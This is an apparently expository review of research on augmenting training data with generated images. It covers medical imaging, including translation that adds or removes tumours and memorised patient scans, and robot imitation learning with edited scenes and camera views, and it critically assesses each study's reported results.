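Training images for a medical model can be inadequate in two ways. First, a disease may look different on another hospital's scanner or under another laboratory's stain, the dye that makes cells visible through a microscope. This is a covariate shift, because the new scanner or stain changes the pixels but not the diagnosis. Second, the source data may contain very few images of a disease or a group of patients. This shortage is a problem even if the model is used only at the hospital where it was trained.

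The generator needs different inputs for each problem. To imitate a scanner or stain, it needs something that identifies how the image was made, such as a hospital number or a set of images from that scanner. To supply rare cases, it needs the diagnosis, and for an under-represented group it also needs the patient's sex, age or ethnicity. A hospital number works only for hospitals in the generator's training data, so it can't be used to imitate an unknown scanner.

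### Tissue, chest X-rays and skin

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested diffusion models in three fields of medical imaging:

| | Lymph node tissue | Chest X-rays | Skin photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find breast cancer that has spread | Recognise five conditions | Distinguish 27 conditions |
| Labelled source data | Three hospitals | One dataset of 201,055 X-rays | Patients in Hawaii and California |
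| Generator's inputs | Diagnosis, with or without hospital | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, with or without sex, age or skin tone |
| Extra unlabelled images | 1.8 million from the same hospitals | None | From the source and both outside populations |
| Generated share of training images | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Outside test | Two other hospitals | 17,723 X-rays from another dataset | Patients in Australia and Colombia |

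On tissue from an unseen hospital, a classifier trained with generated images and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate than one trained with no augmentation, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with colour changes alone. These figures imply that colour changes alone, which take almost no computation, raised accuracy by about 44%. Stains differ mainly in colour, so random colour changes can imitate much of the shift between hospitals. Generated images were more useful when labels were scarce. On new images from the training hospitals, a classifier trained with generated images needed only 1 to 10 labelled examples from each of two hospitals to match the baseline trained with 1,000.

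The X-ray result is better evidence about unseen conditions, because neither the generator nor the classifier was trained on any images from the second dataset. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Training only on synthetic images raised the average AUC on the second dataset by 5.2% and reduced the gap between men and women by 44.6%. The AUC rose by 21.1% for an enlarged heart but hardly changed for partly collapsed lung tissue.

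The largest gains were on skin photos. Ktena and colleagues kept at most 100 images of the under-represented sex in the source data, then had the generator produce images of both sexes equally often. The share of high-risk skin cancers that the classifier detected rose by 27.3% on photos from the source population and by 63.5% on photos from Australia. But the generator had trained on unlabelled Australian photos, so this was unsupervised domain adaptation, not a test on an unseen population.

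Testing models at other sites matters for fairness as well as accuracy. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models made fairer at the training site don't necessarily stay fair elsewhere.

Ktena and colleagues also asked dermatologists to diagnose generated skin images, but the dermatologists considered only half of them good enough to diagnose. On those, their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% agreement among dermatologists on real photos. Ktena and colleagues still advise using generated images only while also collecting more real ones.

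### Translation can add or remove tumours

A developer with unlabelled images from a new scanner can translate the labelled source images into its style and keep the old labels. Few patients have scans from both machines, so the translator usually learns from unpaired images, as CycleGAN does. The same approach can make images of one laboratory's stained samples look like another's. The translated images are supposed to match the target collection, which may differ from the source collection in the proportion of patients who are ill.

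In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested how the share of tumour images in the target collection affects translated scans. They translated simulated brain scans between two MRI settings, FLAIR and T1, which make tissues look different. Half of the source images contained tumours. They trained 11 CycleGANs, varying the share of tumour images in the target collection from 0% to 100%, and ran each on the same 300 unseen images. As that share rose, a separate classifier found tumours in more of the translated images. CycleGAN removed tumours from the scans of ill patients when the target collection had none, and added them to healthy brains when every target image contained one.

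A small example shows how this damages training labels. Suppose tumours appear in a share s of the source images and a share t of the target images. A translator that matches the target exactly must add or remove tumours in at least |s − t| of the images. Take 1,000 source scans and assume that the translator makes only this minimum number of changes:

| | Tumours removed | Tumours added |
|---|---|---|
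| Source scans with a tumour | 400 | 50 |
| Tumour rate in the target collection | 5% | 40% |
| Translated scans with a tumour | 50 | 400 |
| Scans with a wrong label | 350 | 350 |
| Scans labelled "tumour" among those that show one | 100% | 12.5% |
| Scans labelled "tumour" among those that show none | 37% | 0% |

Both cases have the same number of wrong labels, but added tumours do more harm to a classifier that picks the more likely label. Every visible tumour still has the right label when the translator removes tumours, but when it adds them, seven out of eight visible tumours are labelled "healthy", so the classifier learns to label every scan with a tumour healthy. AUC might not reveal this fault, because scans with tumours would still get higher scores than scans without them.

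Cohen and colleagues advise doctors against diagnosing from translated images, but they don't discourage training other models on them. The example suggests that developers should first check whether the two collections have similar disease rates. This is hard if the target images have no labels, although the hospital may know roughly how many of its patients are ill.

Matched scans of the same patients reduce the problem. Cohen and colleagues trained a network on such pairs using only the pixel error and no discriminator, and it was the least affected by the tumour rate. It still failed to translate tumours when its training pairs contained none. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an extra loss that penalises changes inside regions where doctors have marked a tumour. This could keep the translator from removing marked tumours, but not from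 adding new ones elsewhere.

### An early success with few images

Generated images first appealed to medical researchers as a way to enlarge tiny datasets. In *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*, Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018) had CT images of 182 liver lesions from one hospital: 53 cysts, 64 metastases (cancer that has spread from elsewhere) and 65 haemangiomas (benign growths of blood vessels). They trained a separate GAN for each type.

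Accuracy was 57% with no augmentation, 78.6% with rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies, and 85.7% when GAN images were added to those copies. Conventional augmentation produced three quarters of the total gain. The GAN images raised the number of correctly classified lesions by 13, out of 182. Frid-Adar and colleagues chose how many images to add using the same accuracy curves they reported, which probably inflates the result a little.

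Two radiologists tried to tell the real lesions from 120 generated ones and were right only 62.5% and 58.6% of the time. They identified the type of lesion about as well in generated images as in real ones. All the test lesions came from the same hospital as the training lesions, so the study can't show whether the GAN images helped with other scanners.

### Tests at other hospitals

More recent studies have included such tests, with mixed results. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital. Each prompt gave the patient's age, ethnicity and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary. They generated 565,154 images, balanced by sex and as far as possible by ethnicity, and compared four ways of training a classifier. "Pretraining" means training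 on the generated images first and then on the 66,000 real ones. The table gives AUC:

| Test images | Real-only baseline | Synthetic-only | Mixed | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

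Mixed training helped on three of the four outside datasets and made no difference on VinDr or at the home hospital. Pretraining beat the real-only baseline on all four outside datasets and at the home hospital. Both strategies used the same images, so the order in which the classifier saw them evidently mattered, possibly because finishing on real X-rays corrects what the classifier learned from the generator's errors. None of the four strategies tests conventional augmentation as an alternative, which might have achieved part of the gain with less compute.

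After pretraining, fewer than 10,000 real images were enough to match the baseline trained on all 66,000. The generator had learned from the full set, so this could help a hospital with only 10,000 images if it used a generator shared by someone else, but not if it had to train its own.

Pretraining also reduced the difference between patient groups in how often the classifier wrongly labeled an X-ray as normal, by 19.3% on average. The gap in AUC between the best and worst groups usually shrank too, but it grew by 6.8% for groups defined by sex and age on PadChest.

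Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy*, found no clear benefit outside the training region. Their model used a photo of the retina to predict whether a person with diabetes would develop eye disease needing closer monitoring or treatment within two years. The source data were 72,559 eyes from south-east London, of which only 1,351 went on to develop it. They added generated images of such eyes, or repeated the real ones, and measured AUC on 9,071 other London eyes and 2,842 from Birmingham:

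| Added positive cases | London | Birmingham |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 0.756 |
| Real cases repeated once | 0.823 | 0.718 |
| One generated case per real one | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| Two generated cases per real one | 0.851 | 0.717 |
| Four generated cases per real one | 0.844 | 0.750 |

The only statistically significant gain was in London, with two generated cases per real one (p = 0.044), and it might not remain significant after correcting for the several ratios tried. The abstract gives the score at that ratio as 0.845 instead of 0.851. No difference in Birmingham was significant, but the test there was too small to rule out either a useful gain or a serious loss. At most 59 of the Birmingham eyes developed the disease, and the baseline's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.680 to 0.831. The Birmingham patients were also more often South Asian and less often Black, so the camera may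 not be the only difference between the two sites.

Gains in other external tests vary widely. In *Clinical Application of Vision Transformers for Melanoma Classification*, generated images raised the best AUC on an external test set from 0.902 to 0.915. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, cites a study by Brugnara and colleagues in which GAN-generated lesions raised external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* also reports better generalization, but its baseline, trained only on 181 real scans from one centre, scored between 0.487 and 0.626 at four others, which left a lot of room for improvement by almost any method.

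Many studies test their models only on images from the same collection as the training data. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* replaced real training images of leukaemia with generated ones, a tenth at a time, and accuracy stayed stable even with no real images left. The test patients were real but came from a random split of the same data. Another systematic review, *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, concludes that the effect of generated images on medical models has been poorly evaluated overall.

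### Removing the disease but keeping the chest drain

Hospitals also leave misleading cues in images. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air around the lung that makes it collapse, by inserting a drain into the chest. In one large dataset, only 1% of X-rays show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. A counterfactual image that removes the pneumothorax but keeps the drain would show whether a classifier does this.

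An ordinary editor tends to remove both, because its own training images taught it that they go together. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, prevent this with two masks. At each denoising step, the program:

1. follows the prompt, with strong guidance, only inside an "edit" mask around the disease;
2. denoises the rest of the image without a prompt, so that no visible border forms around the edit;
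3. restores the original inside a "keep" mask around the drain.

They applied this to two kinds of classifier. One detected pneumothorax. The other detected COVID-19 and had learned from positive and negative X-rays that came from different hospitals. For COVID-19, the edit removed signs of disease but kept the hospital's lettering and other markings. The correct answer for every edited image was therefore "no disease". The table gives accuracy in percent:

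| Classifier | Real test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, cases from different hospitals | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, cases from one source | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax, ordinary training | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline lung damage and drains | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The COVID-19 classifier trained on cases from different hospitals and the pneumothorax classifier with ordinary training both scored above 93% on real images but failed on most of the edited ones. The classifiers trained to avoid the cues did much better on the same edited images, so flaws in the editing don't explain the failures. The editing also produced 628 test images of drains without pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set.

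Pérez-García and colleagues used the edited images only for testing. Training on them might break the link between drains and disease, much as new backgrounds did for Waterbirds, but this would require masks for the drains and the disease in many training images. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) also used generated images to detect a model's reliance on medical devices, then reduced it with GroupDRO. GroupDRO needs some real exceptions to the correlation between devices and disease, and their data included 350 healthy patients with devices and 260 sick patients without them.

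### Copied patients

A generator trained on few patients may simply reproduce them. This threatens privacy, and it also defeats the purpose of generating images, since a copy adds no variety to the training set. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained latent diffusion models on four collections and generated as many images as each contained. A separate network searched for copies, including flipped or slightly rotated ones. The table shows the results for one type of model, with and without flips and small rotations during the generator's training:

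| Training collection | Patients' images memorised (%) | Generated images that were copies (%) | Memorised, with flips and rotations (%) | Copies, with flips and rotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 242 heart CT scans | 40.5 | 83.1 | 36.0 | 76.3 |
| 904 knee MRI scans | 48.2 | 87.4 | 27.1 | 61.5 |
| 1,000 brain MRI scans | 30.8 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 chest X-rays | 32.6 | 54.5 | 5.6 | 7.3 |

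For the heart scans, only about one generated image in six was new. Conventional augmentation of the generator's training data helped most with the two larger collections. The detector flagged 5.6% of the generated chest X-rays as copies, but these may be almost all false alarms, because it also flagged 5.9% of X-rays that the generator had never seen. Augmentation sometimes lowered image quality, however, and the new brain scans were unrealistic.

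Radiologists checked a sample of the detected copies. Of 25 heart scans, one expert judged 16 to be exact copies and another judged 22, disregarding changes such as rotation or brightness. Most of the X-ray copies differed from the originals in small details, such as a missing blood vessel or wire.

As the training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 X-rays, with each image appearing equally often in training, the share of memorised X-rays fell but their number rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Longer training increased memorisation, and FID did not reliably reveal it. A GAN trained on the same X-rays produced no clear copies, and its image quality was close to that of the diffusion model.

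The bone scan study found no exact replicas, but it compared images mainly by pixel differences and structural similarity. Dar and colleagues point out that such a check can miss a slightly rotated copy, because the copy can differ from the original at many pixels.

### Too few cases to learn from

Generated images would be most useful for rare diseases, but there are few real images of these diseases to train a generator on. If a tumour has an unusual form in 5% of patients, a collection of 20 patients has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no example of that form. A generator trained only on a collection with no examples would have no basis for producing one.

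*AI-powered hierarchical classification of ampullary neoplasms* used a small collection to generate many more images of growths where the bile duct enters the gut. Its GAN learned from 117 images of precancerous growths and 166 of cancers, and generated 2,000 candidates of each kind. Three clinical experts reviewed the candidates, and the researchers kept 1,000 per class. Adding these images improved classification, but the paper acknowledges that the original cases limited their variety. Experts can reject implausible images, but they can't tell which forms of the disease are missing by checking images one at a time.

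Generators can also easily omit small signs of disease. When Nderitu and colleagues generated images of eyes with mild retinopathy, graders consistently saw no retinopathy, probably because the generator failed to draw the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark the early disease. The images still had a good FID of 9.3. A senior grader distinguished all 50 generated images from 50 real ones, partly by their oddly straight or branching vessels, while a junior grader recognised only 28% of the generated ones.

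Under-represented patients can pose the same problem. Moroianu and colleagues discarded a generated X-ray if separate classifiers did not recognise the requested sex, age and ethnicity. Asian patients were the smallest group, with 2,452 real X-rays. Even after repeated attempts, about 37% of the prompts for Asian patients produced no acceptable image, compared with less than 1% for each of the other groups. The classifiers may have rejected some of these images wrongly.

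*The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging* notes that most training collections contain few examples of rare breast cancers. If most of those examples come from one hospital, a generator may reproduce the effects of that hospital's scanner or stain as if they were part of the disease, a risk that *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* describes. A downstream model trained on the generated images could then learn to identify the disease by those effects. Detecting this requires real cases from a second hospital, which are scarce because the disease is rare.

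## Robot training with altered scenes and camera views

The label on a robot's training image is usually a movement, rather than a description of the picture as it usually is for driving or medical models. A person steers the robot through a task while the system records each camera frame and the robot's action at that moment. In imitation learning, a network called a policy then learns to predict the action from the frame. Recording these demonstrations is slow. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* that the 130,000 demonstrations behind Google's RT-1 policy took 13 robots and 17 months. Many robot datasets contain only a few hours of recordings from one room, and a policy trained on them may fail after a change as small as a different tablecloth.

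A generator can add new tablecloths to the recordings, as long as the recorded action stays correct. Chen, Kiami and colleagues (2023), in *GenAug*, built their method on this condition. If o is a recorded frame, a its action and o′ an edited copy, the policy f trains on both pairs by maximising

$$\sum_{(o,a)} \big[\log f(a \mid o) + \log f(a \mid o')\big]$$

This teaches it to make the same movement in response to both frames.

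Suppose the robot is picking up a black mug. An edit can make the mug red, the table marble or the room a garage without changing where the gripper has to close. If the edit shifts the mug by three centimetres, the recorded action may close the gripper on air, making the label wrong however good the image looks. An added object can also block the arm's path, and a mug turned to glass might need a different grip. Chen and colleagues' system checks whether added objects overlap with the mug but doesn't account for friction or the arm's whole path. Because these edits reuse recorded actions, they can't teach the robot new movements.

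### From recording to edited copy

Methods differ in the details, but most go through these steps:

1. **Segmentation.** A program finds the robot, the objects it handles and the surface they stand on. Yu and colleagues use a detector that takes object names as text. Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, find the robot by placing a 3D model of it at the recorded joint angles and projecting the model into each camera.
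2. **Masking.** The program protects the pixels that determine the action. To add a can to an open drawer, for example, Yu and colleagues take the mask of the drawer and subtract the robot arm and the object in its grip.
3. **Generation.** A diffusion model fills the unprotected region from a text prompt. If the handled object itself has to change, a depth map or edge drawing holds its shape and position.
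4. **Consistency.** The new table should look the same in every frame and from every camera. Editing each frame separately can make it flicker.
5. **Labels.** The program copies the actions unchanged. If the black mug is now red, it also has to rewrite the instruction "pick up the black mug".

Flicker may matter less than it seems. Yu and colleagues edited every frame separately and saw no loss of performance with RT-1.

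There are two ways to avoid it. Tandon and colleagues generate one room and one table surface for each recording, then use the known camera positions to render them in every frame. This is also fast, because the diffusion model doesn't have to run on each frame. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a video generator to redraw the whole recording from the edges in its frames. This needs no masks, but the generator can change any pixel, so the outlines of the gripper and objects can drift.

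### GenAug and ROSIE

Chen and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks, all at one table, and made 100 edited copies of each. Their robot picked up objects from above with a suction cup, so even replacing a basket with a bucket left the point of contact roughly where it was. This allowed unusually large edits. The policy succeeded in 85% of 100 trials in new surroundings, but in only 45% with new objects to pick up and 52% with new places to put them.

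The comparison with unedited training data is weaker evidence because the robot didn't move. Chen and colleagues only checked whether each policy predicted the right points for picking up and putting down objects. In new surroundings, 80% of predictions were correct with generated images in the training data and 38% without them.

A larger comparison in simulation included a rival method that replaced the table and background with random photos. In new surroundings, this simple method won four of six comparisons against the version of GenAug that used the same colour-only input. GenAug did better in every comparison involving new objects, which random backgrounds do not imitate.

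Yu and colleagues' method, ROSIE, edited recordings from the RT-1 collection. In the most striking test, they took 779 recordings of a robot putting a can in an open drawer and replaced the drawer with a metal sink. The can still had to go to the same place, so the actions remained valid. These are success rates on the real robot, in percent:

| Task | Without generated images | With generated images |
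|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cloth, an object absent from training | 25 | 75 |
| Put a can in a sink | 0 | 60 |
| Pick up a can against new backgrounds | 33 | 71 |
| Put a bag in a cluttered drawer | 38 | 55 |
| Pick up a can among other cans | 33 | 37 |

The sink result comes from only ten trials. The last row comes from 27 trials, and the difference there is a single success. For the cloth, Yu and colleagues also tried changing the instructions without changing the images. This raised success only to 30%, so changing the images also helped. They didn't compare ROSIE with conventional augmentation.

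Generated clutter also helped a model that judges from images whether the robot has completed its task. Its F1 score rose from 0.19 to 0.57 on drawers containing unfamiliar objects and did not change on ordinary drawers.

### A green screen did better

Teoh, Patidar and colleagues (2024), in *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation*, tested whether a generator is necessary at all. They recorded demonstrations in front of green screens and replaced the green pixels with other images, as film studios do. They compared this with their own version of the GenAug and ROSIE approach, which used a fast form of Stable Diffusion. The table shows average success over eight tasks in three new scenes, with about 112 trials for each task and method:

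| Training images | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55 |
| Conventional augmentation | 70 |
| Generated backgrounds, masks from a segmentation model | 75 |
| Generated backgrounds, masks from a green screen | 77 |
| Random textures, masks from a green screen | 91 |

Random textures outperformed generated kitchens and living rooms by 14 points with the same masks, so poor masks explain little of the generator's disadvantage. They did cause visible errors, though. In images from the robot's wrist camera, the generator sometimes painted over the gripper as if it were background.

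The textures probably worked because they were varied. On two of the tasks, training with plain colours gave 65% success, while training with a set of richly varied textures gave 87%. A policy that sees a different pattern behind the same drawer every time learns to ignore the background, even if the pattern could not occur in a real kitchen. Liu and colleagues similarly found that pet classifiers trained on images with implausible backgrounds did as well as those trained on images with plausible ones.

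Random textures also took 0.009 seconds per frame, compared with 2.5 seconds for the full generative method. But someone has to put up the green screen before recording, so they can't improve existing recordings. The same method can vary the handled object, but only if that object is green too. Teoh and colleagues tried this with a green cup, then tested the policy on eight other objects. Average success rose from 45% to 61%, but on cups it fell from 95% to 83%, probably because such strong changes made the policy's estimate of the cup's shape less certain.

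### NVIDIA's ten scenes

*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* includes a robot experiment with Cosmos-Transfer2.5, the video model that NVIDIA also adapted to driving. A two-armed robot had to pick up an apple and a bowl, put the apple in the bowl and set the bowl down. The team recorded 100 demonstrations, all with a grey apple, a grey bowl and the same background. The model then generated five variants of each, with different object colours, tables, lighting and backgrounds. Edge maps preserved the layout, and a lightly blurred copy of the robot's pixels kept its appearance close to the original.

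NVIDIA compared three policies in the original scene and nine altered ones, with three trials in each. Conventional augmentation consisted of random changes to colour, brightness, noise and sharpness. The table shows the number of successes:

| Test scenes | Trials | No augmentation | Conventional | Cosmos-Transfer2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| New fruit, bowl, tablecloths or spotlight | 15 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
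| Extra objects, black cabinet or open drawers | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| New fruit, bowl and tablecloth together | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All ten scenes | 30 | 1 | 5 | 24 |

On the nine altered scenes alone, the counts were 0, 2 and 21 of 27.

Three trials reveal very little about a single scene. With 3 successes in 3 trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate has a lower limit p at which three successes in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

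$$p^3 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.29$$

The confidence interval for the success rate runs from 29% to 100% for 3 successes in 3 trials, and from 0% to 71% for 0 successes in 3, so even the largest possible difference in one scene is weak evidence. Results from such small samples can be erratic. The policy trained with Cosmos images succeeded in one of three trials with a beige tablecloth, but in all three when the fruit and bowl were new as well.

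Pooling the altered scenes gives firmer evidence, with intervals of 58% to 91% for 21 of 27 and 1% to 24% for 2 of 27. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the trials as independent, although trials in one scene share the same setup. Still, the gap is too large to attribute to chance in the trials. The policy also did well with extra objects and open drawers, which the prompts didn't cover.

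The experiment can't show how much of the gain required a video model. It didn't include a comparison with random textures, and the policy trained without augmentation was so fragile that it failed two of three trials in the original scene. NVIDIA attributes those failures to small differences that people wouldn't notice.

### From simulation to a real warehouse floor

In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) used the same video model to make simulated images look real. Their robot carries goods around warehouses, and its policy steers using a single colour camera. They built a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the research centre where they would test the robot, and recorded simulated drives in it. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 then converted every drive into a realistic video that matched the original frame by frame, so the recorded actions still applied.

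The headline result is a rise in real-world success from 65.3% to 91.7%. The policy that scored 65.3%, however, had trained only in NVIDIA's own simulated environments and had never seen the research centre or its digital twin. The fair comparison is with a policy trained in the digital twin without the redrawn videos. Each system had about 30 real trials in each scenario, and the table shows the percentage that succeeded:

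| Scenario | Trained elsewhere | Digital twin | Digital twin and Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Narrow aisle | 83.3 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| Parked robots and carts | 6.7 | 54.8 | 83.3 |
| Moving robots | 71.4 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Average | 65.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 |

Training in the digital twin accounts for about two thirds of the rise in success rate, and the Cosmos images account for the other 8.8 points. Most of those 8.8 points come from one scenario, in which parked robots and carts blocked the route. The trained model succeeded there in 17 of 31 trials without the Cosmos images and 25 of 30 with them. The robot's existing navigation system, which uses laser sensors and a map, succeeded in every trial.

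The policies trained with and without Cosmos images did about equally well in a simulated copy of the blocked route, at 71% and 72%, and their performance differed noticeably only on the real floor. This supports the view that realistic appearance made the difference. But on the real floor, the policy trained with Cosmos images also collided 0.24 times per trial, while the other never collided.

Adding the redrawn videos doubled the training data, from 605 to 1,210 episodes for the part of the network that predicts how scenes change and from 240 to 480 for the part that learned from an automatic driver. Judging by the listed number of passes, the two parts processed about 1.4 and 1.9 times as many episodes in total, although the listed training times are almost equal. Adding a second copy of each drive with conventional augmentation instead would have controlled for the extra data. Three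 of the nine authors work at NVIDIA, which makes both Cosmos and the navigation policy, and the other six work for the robot's manufacturer.

### Moving the camera

A robot's camera may sit in a slightly different place after a repair or in another building. If the recorded actions describe movements of the robot's own joints or gripper, they stay correct when only the camera moves. A generator could therefore redraw each recording from other viewpoints and keep the same actions as labels.

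The difficulty is that the new view includes things the original camera couldn't see. When a camera moves sideways by a distance b, an object at depth d shifts in the image by

$$s = \frac{fb}{d}$$

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 600 and a move of 10 cm, a box 0.8 metres away shifts by 75 pixels and a wall 2 metres away by 30. A strip of wall up to 45 pixels wide appears from behind the box. The generator has to invent what is there. If it draws bare wall where a second object stood, or adds an object that wasn't there, the policy learns from a scene in which the recorded action may make no sense.

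A version of Cosmos-Transfer2.5 performs a harder task, using the view from a robot's head camera to generate the views from cameras on both grippers. NVIDIA presents the model's ability to fill in hidden regions as an advantage. It tested a related version, which generates outside views from new camera positions, on 80 videos. The tests measured whether the generated camera followed the requested path and whether matching points in different views lined up. An invented object would pass both checks if it appeared consistently in every view, and neither check measures whether a robot trained on the videos succeeds.

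*InfiNoVA* (2026) measures robot success on four tasks. A policy trained from one viewpoint succeeded in about 65% of trials from that viewpoint but 7.5% from random viewpoints. Adding views generated with an earlier method, VISTA, left success from random viewpoints at 7.5%. Adding views generated with *InfiNoVA*'s own method raised it to 40.5%, recovering 57% of the loss. The benefit of generated views therefore depends on how they are made. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) also identifies the fidelity of generated views as a limit of this approach.

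In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead train the policy to estimate where the gripper and relevant objects are relative to the camera. This gave 68.1% success on four real tasks, compared with 3.1% for ordinary training from a fixed view and 30.6% for the best alternative they tried. They also found that several policies relied heavily on the robot's joint readings, a shortcut that new images alone may not remove.

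### Altered scenes in tests outside NVIDIA

Tandon and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, ran one of the larger real-robot tests. They recorded 1,793 demonstrations of three tasks: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. In the best-controlled comparison, they replaced half of the recordings with edited versions and kept the amount of data and training the same. They also compared their method with RoboEngine, which generates a background for each frame, and with "masked noise", which covers everything except the robot and task objects with static, blur, large pixels, black or altered colours. Each percentage below comes from 150 trials:

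| Training data | Training steps | Original setup | Extra objects | Steel table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30,000 | 66.7 | 18.0 | 50.7 |
| Half real, half edited | 30,000 | 76.7 | 45.3 | 67.3 |
| Real and masked noise | 45,000 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| Real and RoboEngine | 45,000 | 57.3 | 53.3 | 41.3 |
| Real and two edited sets | 45,000 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 60.7 |

Replacing half the data with edited versions more than doubled success when extra objects were present, although the edits changed only the room or the table surface. But on the cup task in its original setup, success fell from 86% to 72%. Tandon and colleagues trained only one policy for each task and data mixture, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

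Masked noise did about as well as RoboEngine in the test with extra objects and better in the other two tests. Tandon and colleagues' edits beat both, but the policy trained on them had three sets of data, while the others had two. As with the green screen, much of the benefit seems to come from making the background unpredictable, which doesn't require a generator.

RoboEngine's result fits a pattern of generative methods looking weaker when groups other than their developers test them. Teoh and colleagues' version of GenAug and ROSIE beat conventional augmentation by only five points, and VISTA brought no gain. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully, so the true benefit may lie between these results and those reported by the methods' developers.

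*RoboAug* (2026) covers a wider range of conditions, including 170 new background textures and 20 kinds of lighting, and reports that its method consistently outperforms unaugmented training.

Kim and colleagues changed the object the robot handles. Masked noise doesn't change that object, and a green screen method can change it only if it was green when recorded. Their first robot learned from 43 recordings with a red cube, plus a redrawn copy of each with a blue cube and a matching instruction. The policy succeeded in 9 of 21 trials when asked for the blue cube with a red one beside it, compared with 0 of 21 without the redrawn copies. A second robot learned four tasks from 100 recordings with black objects and seven recoloured versions of each recording. The recoloured versions raised its success with coloured objects from 0 of 40 trials to 19 of 40.

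These gains depended on knowing roughly which colours to generate. Kim and colleagues did not test separately against colour jitter, the random colour changes used in conventional augmentation, arguing that it can't recolour a single object or match the instruction. That argument is good for the blue cube, where the robot had to connect a word with a colour, but less convincing for the second robot, which only had to ignore colour.

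Their simulated tests show why the real recordings should stay in the training set. On the standard tasks of LIBERO, a robot benchmark, training on equal shares of recorded and redrawn data gave 96.5% success, about the same as recordings alone (96.9%). On altered versions of the tasks, the mixture raised success from 82.3% to 85.5%. The largest gain, 22.5 points, was for new camera positions, even though the edits had never changed the camera position. Training on synthetic data alone gave 77.0% on the standard tasks and 64.3% on the altered ones. Kim and colleagues attribute these lower scores partly to the rewritten instructions, which no longer matched the wording of the test, and partly to images that only approximate what the robot sees.

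## Whether generated variety replaces data from the target conditions

Conditions missing from the source data may still appear in the generator's training data, and the developer may name them in the prompt. How strongly a gain is evidence about new conditions depends on how much of it came from the generator's training data and how much from the prompt.

### Who already had the condition?

Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, ran an early experiment that helps separate them. They trained classifiers on 130,000 photos from 100 ImageNet classes plus an equal number of other images. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over three networks. DeepAugment distorts the source photos by passing them through image networks with randomly altered weights, and uses no text-to-image model.

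| Images added | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 49.8 |
| From a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet | 27.9 | 55.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a [class]" | 35.7 | 59.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a rendition of a [class]" | 46.3 | 67.8 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 48.4 | 71.2 |
| DeepAugment | 45.2 | 67.2 |

The generator trained only on ImageNet gave no improvement on sketches. Stable Diffusion, which was trained on web images, improved results by about 7 points even when the prompt asked for photos, and changing "photo" to "rendition" added another 10.6. Most of the gain therefore came from describing roughly what the test would contain in the prompt. DeepAugment came within about 4 points of the best result on both test sets without any sketches in its training data or any hint about the target.

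Fine-tuning the generator on the source data removed most of the benefit. With all of ImageNet and a ResNeXt-50 classifier, Stable Diffusion's images raised accuracy on sketches from 25.0% to 40.1%. After one pass of fine-tuning on ImageNet photos, the generator's images raised accuracy only to 28.2%.

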